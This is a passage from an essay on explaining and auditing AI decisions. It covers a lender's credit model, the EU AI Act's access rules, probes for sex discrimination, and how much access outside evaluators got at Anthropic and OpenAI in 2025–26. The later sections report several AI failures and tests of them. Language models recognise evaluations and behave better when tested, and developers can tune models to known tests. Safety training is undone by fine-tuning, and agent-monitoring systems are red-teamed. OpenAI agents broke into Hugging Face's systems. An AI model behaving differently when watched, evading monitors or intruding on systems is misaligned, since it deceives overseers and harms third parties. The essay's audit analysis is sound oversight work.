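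But a justification alone would be dangerous, because a company can write a reasonable defence of a decision that its model based on other factors. A higher court can check a judge's stated reasons against the law, even if nobody knows what the judge was thinking. A lender's model makes thousands of decisions, and a good argument for refusing C doesn't show that the model would refuse other people in C's position. If the model had relied on gender, a letter about C's debt could be persuasive and still conceal the discrimination.

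Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications from details of the case and the output of technical methods. He recognises that these drafts can contain invented facts and proposes adding logical rules written by experts. This might improve accuracy, but it would also make persuasive letters very easy to produce. The technical explanation therefore has to come first, so that someone can check whether the reasons in the letter match what the decision-making model did.

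Under the CJEU's wording, C needs both a faithful account of how the data led to the refusal and reasons for treating people that way. A justification that ignored the procedure "actually applied" would not be enough, and neither would raw technical output that C couldn't understand.

### When explanations discourage appeals

*A Procedural Sedative* (2025) calls the right to an explanation one of the most important remedies people have for contesting AI. This assumes that explanations make people more able, and where appropriate more willing, to object. A 2026 experiment with 859 UK adults found that explanations raised people's trust and lowered their intention to appeal.

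That isn't necessarily bad. Someone who learns that a refusal was correct can save time by not appealing, and the Dutch authority mentions fewer unnecessary objections as a benefit for organisations. What matters is which people give up. Suppose that a lender refuses 100 applicants, 20 of them wrongly, and that explanations reduce the number who intend to appeal from 50 to 30. This could happen in two very different ways:

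| | Wrongly refused people who would appeal | Correctly refused people who would appeal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 10 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 50 |
| With explanations that help people judge their case | 18 of 20 | 12 of 80 | 30 |
| With explanations that only reassure them | 4 of 20 | 26 of 80 | 30 |

The overall fall is the same in both cases, but only the first kind of explanation supports the right to contest. The experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Kaur and their colleagues give some reason to fear the second, because participants often missed signs of a mistake or explained them away. But those participants were not appealing against decisions about themselves, and people with a loan at stake may look harder for errors.

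The result doesn't undermine the legal right, since people without an explanation would have even less to base an appeal on. But it makes complaint numbers a poor measure of success, because a lender whose explanations reduce complaints might have informed its customers well or merely reassured them. To find out which, a regulator could review a random sample of refusals, including uncontested ones, and check whether the people with good grounds to appeal had done so.

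## What regulators and auditors can learn from model internals

A regulator reviewing a sample of refusals can't rely on the letters applicants received, because the company wrote them. The regulator needs results that it can reproduce and that would have come out differently if the company's account were false.

The lender told C that it would have approved the loan if C's debt had been £1,000. A regulator can check this by running the model with that figure. The claim that debt was "the main reason" is harder to check, because it depends on a comparison the lender didn't state. No single run could confirm a claim that the model ignores applicants' sex.

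The regulator also has to make sure it is testing the right model. It could run 10,000 past applications through the model and compare the scores with the lender's records. If the scores don't match, either the records are wrong or the lender has supplied a different version, and testing that version would reveal little about the original decisions.

### What each level of access allows

The tests an auditor can run depend on the access the company gives. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, which covers only inputs and outputs, from white-box access to all of a model's workings. Grey-box access lies between them and can include activations. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the company developed and uses the model.

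| Access | Tests it makes possible | What the auditor still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | Check whether the company tested for a problem and what it reported | Confirm that the reports match the model |
| Queries (black-box) | Change an applicant's details, compare results for men and women, search for bad outputs | See how the model produced an output |
| Activations (grey-box) | Train probes, list neighbours, draw plots | Test whether the model uses what a probe finds |
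| Weights (white-box) | Delete directions, trace features, search for failures with gradients, train the model further | Find out why the company built it that way |
| Training data, code and staff (outside-the-box) | Trace a problem to the data or to a design choice | Observe the model's behaviour without also running it |

More access of one kind doesn't make up for a lack of another. An auditor could have all of the lender's paperwork but be unable to run the model, or have the weights but not know where the training data came from. A company could also supply a table of vectors for the Embedding Projector without letting the auditor run the model.

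Companies worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest what they call de facto white-box access, in which auditors can run any test they like on the company's servers but cannot copy the weights. Auditors could also work on the company's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear sites. Remote access is hard to secure because some results, such as weights multiplied by activations, might let someone reconstruct parts of the model. Casper and colleagues say that designing a system that is both flexible and secure is an open research problem.

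### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets different rules for high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, and general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. For high-risk systems, it distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it, though a lender that builds its own model is both.

*Article 11* of the EU AI Act requires providers to write technical documentation before they put a high-risk system into service, and to keep it up to date. It must contain enough information for authorities to assess whether the system complies. *Annex IV* lists the contents, which include the system's general logic, the main design choices, the training data, and signed and dated test reports. Providers must also describe how they measured potentially discriminatory impacts and how accurate the system is for particular groups.

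Annex IV also requires providers to describe "the relevance of the different parameters". This phrase more plausibly refers to the main factors and settings than to weights, the usual meaning of "parameters" in machine learning, because nobody could usefully describe the relevance of millions of weights one at a time. It doesn't require providers to examine any internal vectors.

Article 13 requires instructions for use that help deployers interpret the system's output and use it properly. Several of the relevant items, including information for explaining an output and performance figures for particular groups, are required only "where applicable" or "when appropriate". According to Recital 72, the aim is to address the opacity and complexity of some systems. A provider could try to do that with a clear formula, a list of limitations or a set of counterfactuals.

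*Article 14* requires that the people responsible for human oversight be able to notice unexpected performance, override the system and interpret its output correctly, taking into account "the interpretation tools and methods available". They must also be able to stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automatic output. These aims can conflict. In the apartment experiments, people who could see how a model worked were often worse at correcting its mistakes, so supplying an interpretation tool wouldn't by itself show that an overseer could use it well.

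These duties apply to systems like the lender's from 2 December 2027, according to an annotated edition of *Article 13*. Few such systems will have an outside assessor before they go into use. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) distinguishes internal assessments from those by a third party, called a notified body, and the Act assigns credit scoring to internal assessment. Under *Annex VII*, even a notified body gets access to a trained model and its parameters only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means.

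The Commission has much broader powers over general-purpose models. It has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to a Commission press release. Under Article 92, its AI Office may evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or if the information it has requested from the provider is insufficient. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the earlier request for information as the foundation of the arrangement. If the Commission then requests access to the model, the provider must grant it or face a fine.

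The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) sets out what the Commission can request. Access may include the weights, the source code and everything the provider's employees can see, as well as the ability "to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". The regulation doesn't define "system state", but reading and changing activations seems to fit. The Commission can also order the provider to stop logging what its evaluators do, which would make it harder for the provider to learn the tests and prepare for them.

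Providers of general-purpose models can also sign a voluntary code of practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says regulators will treat adherence to the code as evidence of compliance with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the code's rules on outside evaluators, who should have adequate access to the model, such as access to its activations and gradients. A signatory doesn't need outside evaluators if it can't find any after reasonable efforts, or if it has shown that its model is as safe as a comparable one.

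| Text | Main duty | What it says about internals |
|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Document the system and its tests | General logic, but nothing on representations |
| Article 13 | Give deployers usable instructions | Nothing on representations |
| Article 14 | Make human oversight possible | Interpretation tools, as an example |
| Annex VII | Let a notified body assess the system | Access to the trained model as a last resort |
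| Article 92 and the 2026 regulation | Give the Commission access on request | Access may include weights and system state |
| Code of practice | Give outside evaluators adequate access | Activations and gradients, as examples |

None of these texts requires anyone to inspect a model's representations. The Commission may inspect them for general-purpose models, and a notified body may occasionally do so for other systems. A lender could comply with Articles 11, 13 and 14 without looking at an embedding.

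### A probe that detects applicants' sex

Suppose a regulator nevertheless obtains full access to the lender's larger model, which represents each applicant as a vector of 300 numbers. The application form has no question about sex, but the regulator knows it from other records. Its auditor takes 10,000 past applications, half from women and half from men, and trains a probe to predict sex from the vectors. On applicants not used in training, the probe is right 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

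She then removes the probe's direction from every vector and runs the rest of the model. Only 20 decisions (0.2%) change, and in each one the model approves a woman it had previously refused.

| | Approved originally | Approved after the removal |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 men | 3,000 (60.0%) | 3,000 (60.0%) |
| 5,000 women | 2,250 (45.0%) | 2,270 (45.4%) |

The 90% figure shows that the model encodes sex, as any model that approves men more often than women must to some extent. Someone who guessed from this lender's decisions alone that everyone approved was a man and everyone refused was a woman would be right about 3,000 men and 2,750 women, or 57.5% of applicants. The form may reveal sex much more reliably, for instance through people's occupations, so the auditor should train the same kind of probe on the form itself. If that probe also reaches 90%, the model has only kept information that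 was already in the form.

The removal is weak evidence that the model uses this direction. If it had only disturbed the scores at random, about half the changes should have been new refusals. She should also check that removing random directions has less effect, as in the tests on BERT.

Even then, she couldn't conclude that the model had refused these 20 women because of their sex. The probe's direction may also carry information about part-time work, which is more common among women. She could test this by checking whether the direction predicts part-time work among men alone.

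An effect of 0.2% can still matter. If the lender makes 500,000 similar decisions a year, the same rate would mean 1,000 extra refusals of women. Counting only changed decisions can also hide smaller changes in the scores. If the removal raised every woman's estimated probability of repayment by half a percentage point, and 40 women were spread evenly less than one point below the approval threshold, only 20 of them would cross it. If the lender also used the probability to set interest rates, the 2,250 women it approved could be paying slightly more.

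### Why outcome statistics are still needed

The removal reduced the gap in approval rates from 15 to 14.6 percentage points, and the auditor still has to explain the rest. Part of it might come from a second copy of the same information, which she could look for by training a new probe on the altered vectors. But most of it might not come from a representation of sex at all.

Under European law, direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as sex. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. Suppose the form asks about gaps in employment, women have more of them because of parental leave, and the model lowers the score for each gap. The model could do this without representing sex itself, and removing the direction the probe found might leave the penalty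 almost unchanged.

The auditor can find the penalty for employment gaps with queries alone, by removing the gaps from women's applications and rerunning the model. She can then compare approval rates for men and women with similar incomes and debts. If the rates are 58% and 57%, income and debt probably explain most of the overall difference in approvals. If they are 62% and 50%, something else on the form matters a great deal. Whether the lender can justify the penalty depends partly on how well employment gaps predict repayment, which the auditor can't learn from the model's vectors.

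Outcome statistics also have limits. The lender knows who repaid only among the people it approved, so it can't tell how many of the women it refused would have repaid. If approved women repay more often than approved men, the lender may have set a higher threshold for women, or more of the approved women may have been far above the same threshold. The statistics also require data about sex or ethnicity that the lender may not hold. The AI Act allows especially sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to be processed to detect and correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be good enough.

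So the auditor should begin with the outcomes, which show whether there is a difference to explain. Queries can then identify many of the causes, and internal tests can help if the form has too many variables to change one at a time. The auditor should keep investigating while a gap of nearly 15 points remains, even if a deletion test gives a low figure.

### How strong the case for internal access is

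Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too limited for a rigorous audit, first because there are far too many possible inputs to test. If a model fails on one input in 100,000, an auditor who tries 10,000 at random has a 90% chance of finding no failures. They point out that someone with the weights can use gradients to search for failures directly. For vision models, this is much more effective than an unguided search.

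This argument is strong for large models but weak for the lender's first one, which has only three input variables. A computer can quickly test all 130,000 combinations of 100 incomes, 100 levels of debt and 13 numbers of missed payments, but a language model has too many possible inputs to test this way.

White-box access also lets auditors train a model further to look for dormant abilities. Casper and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety training of large language models. An auditor who can only ask questions might conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability when it has only learned to refuse. This is a good reason to give auditors more access, and such testing doesn't require them to understand the model's representations.

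The argument that interpretability gives stronger assurances is less secure. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who worries that a language model tells conservative and liberal users what they want to hear. Queries can reassure the auditor only by producing examples in which the model doesn't do this. It would be much stronger evidence if no classifier could tell from the model's representations whether the user was conservative or liberal.

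The reasoning is sound, because a model can't adjust its answer to information it has lost. Likewise, if no classifier of any kind could tell men's vectors from women's in the lender's model, the scores computed from those vectors would have the same distribution for both. But an auditor can show only that the classifiers she tried have failed. A simple probe may miss information stored in a more complicated pattern, and a language model has many layers and positions to check. More often, the probe succeeds, and she still doesn't know whether the model uses the information.

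Casper and colleagues admit that these methods are imperfect, and some evidence since 2024 has been discouraging. They cite sparse autoencoders as recent progress, but Google DeepMind later found that simple probes were better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests. They also expect white-box access to improve explanations of single decisions because it allows the use of gradients. Yet the saliency maps from guided backpropagation, a gradient method, barely changed when researchers randomised the network's weights. White-box access makes better tests possible, but an auditor can still choose a bad one.

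*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access. Its main reason is that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, whatever happens inside it. This is an important advantage over attributions and feature labels, which can be wrong about the model even if the auditor makes no mistakes.

That guarantee depends on the company supplying the system it really uses, including any filters around the model, and on the system behaving the same way in a test as in normal use. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the tests can adjust a model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Anthropic's work with the Jacobian lens suggests that language models can also recognise some tests without help and behave better as a result.

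These two positions are compatible, since one concerns the minimum for an informative audit and the other what a rigorous audit needs. For credit decisions, queries combined with the lender's records will usually reveal more about discrimination than a probe would. Internal access is more valuable for large models whose worst failures are rare, or which might behave differently when tested. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* had three contributors who worked at Apollo Research, which carries out such evaluations and would benefit from greater access, but most of the argument doesn't depend on trusting them.

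### Explanations chosen by the company under audit

Companies often offer their own explanations instead of access to their models. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt and colleagues, 2022) argues that authorities shouldn't rely on a company's after-the-fact explanations when its interests conflict with those of the people receiving them. A company under audit wants an accurate model and explanations that nobody can successfully contest. Since a complex model's decision has no single correct explanation, the company can choose a convenient one.

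Slack and colleagues had already shown that someone can build a discriminatory model to deceive LIME and SHAP. Bordt and colleagues make the broader claim that the company may not need to deceive anyone. For example, the lender could choose a convenient baseline and truthfully tell applicant F that income had contributed nothing, and an authority that checked the calculation would find no error.

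The argument is weakest in claiming that explanations have no correct answer, which is true of attributions but not of every statement a company might make. There is one correct answer to whether the lender would have approved C with a debt of £1,000, and anyone who can run the model can check it. The lender can still choose which counterfactuals to report, but a regulator could ask for every single change that would have reversed the decision, within stated limits. The argument also doesn't apply to a developer looking for bugs, who has no reason to choose a misleading explanation.

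Evidence from inside a model can be reported selectively. The auditor in the sex discrimination example had to choose a layer, a type of probe and a method of deletion. If the lender had run the test itself, it could have tried six layers and three methods and obtained 18 results, in which between 0.2% and 4% of decisions changed. It could then have reported only the 0.2% result without saying anything false.

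Regulators can reduce this problem by setting the method before anyone sees the results, asking for all the results, and running at least some of the tests themselves. Running their own tests is the most important step because a company can also influence the data and the version of the model. Bordt's argument supports that of Casper and colleagues here, since a regulator without access has to accept tests the company has chosen.

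### What outside evaluators saw in 2025 and 2026

Most published evidence about the internals of leading models comes from their developers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks released in September 2025, described tests in which researchers suppressed representations linked to recognising an evaluation. Suppressing some of them made the model misbehave somewhat more often. The finding was useful and unflattering to Anthropic, but the company's own staff chose the representations and measured the effects. Outsiders can't repeat the work without access to the model's internals.

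*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) reports that outside assessors could usually see only a model's inputs and outputs. Those with more access often received documents and answers from staff. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. For METR's review of a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic provided an unredacted copy and a draft of its own internal review, and METR asked key employees questions.

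A later review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, drew on answers to more than two dozen questions and on five passages missing from the public version. Such material can reveal gaps in a company's reasoning, but checking a report against the company's other documents doesn't independently test the report's claims about the model's representations.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, which are the working notes a model writes before answering. These notes are easier to read than activations, but the model may leave out things that affect its answer.

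Some of the clearest results came from tests of the companies' safeguards. METR lists a three-week exercise in which one of its staff looked for weaknesses in Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents, and a similar one at OpenAI with an employee of Redwood Research, another nonprofit. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. Such results are easier to interpret than the label on an internal feature, because evaluators can try to evade a monitoring system and see whether it raises the alarm.

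Greater access also creates more material than people can read. Three outside researchers investigated after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The researchers acknowledged that these agents had much worse judgement than people. An authority with a right to see everything would have the same problem unless it had enough staff.

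### The pledges to embed evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to its employees', and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Later that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included working with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that evaluators lacked uniform rules and had less power than the companies they assessed. Researchers also told NPR that test results often fail to predict how a model will behave elsewhere.

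Anthropic has gone further in keeping its promise. In October, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Withholding the architecture could limit work on representations, since activations are hard to interpret without knowing how the layers fit together.

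Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish. Faculty, another evaluator, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, which will also pay for the evaluation. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

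OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and said they would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training data and model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) among these resources. The assessors have different tasks, and Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, describes the limits on each.

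| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Test whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI chooses which staff it can interview and may withhold information |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training to find bugs and improve alignment | The announcement promises "deep access" without defining it |
| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
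| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it fell short of the pledge but welcomed the choice of assessors and was glad the work was happening at all. Both points seem fair. Access to checkpoints would be a real advance on querying a finished model, but assessors can't easily show they have looked in the right places if the company decides where they may look.

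Goodfire is the only one of the four whose task centres on model internals. ITPro reports that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish its findings. That suits debugging, but a regulator could use the findings as evidence only if they described the layers, directions and comparisons in enough detail for another group with access to the model to reproduce them.

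The Commission could avoid some of these problems by using its power to demand access to general-purpose models. When it appoints an expert, it has to consider the expert's contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This rule would count against Accenture, but it could also count against experienced evaluators such as METR and Apollo, whose access depends on agreements with those providers.
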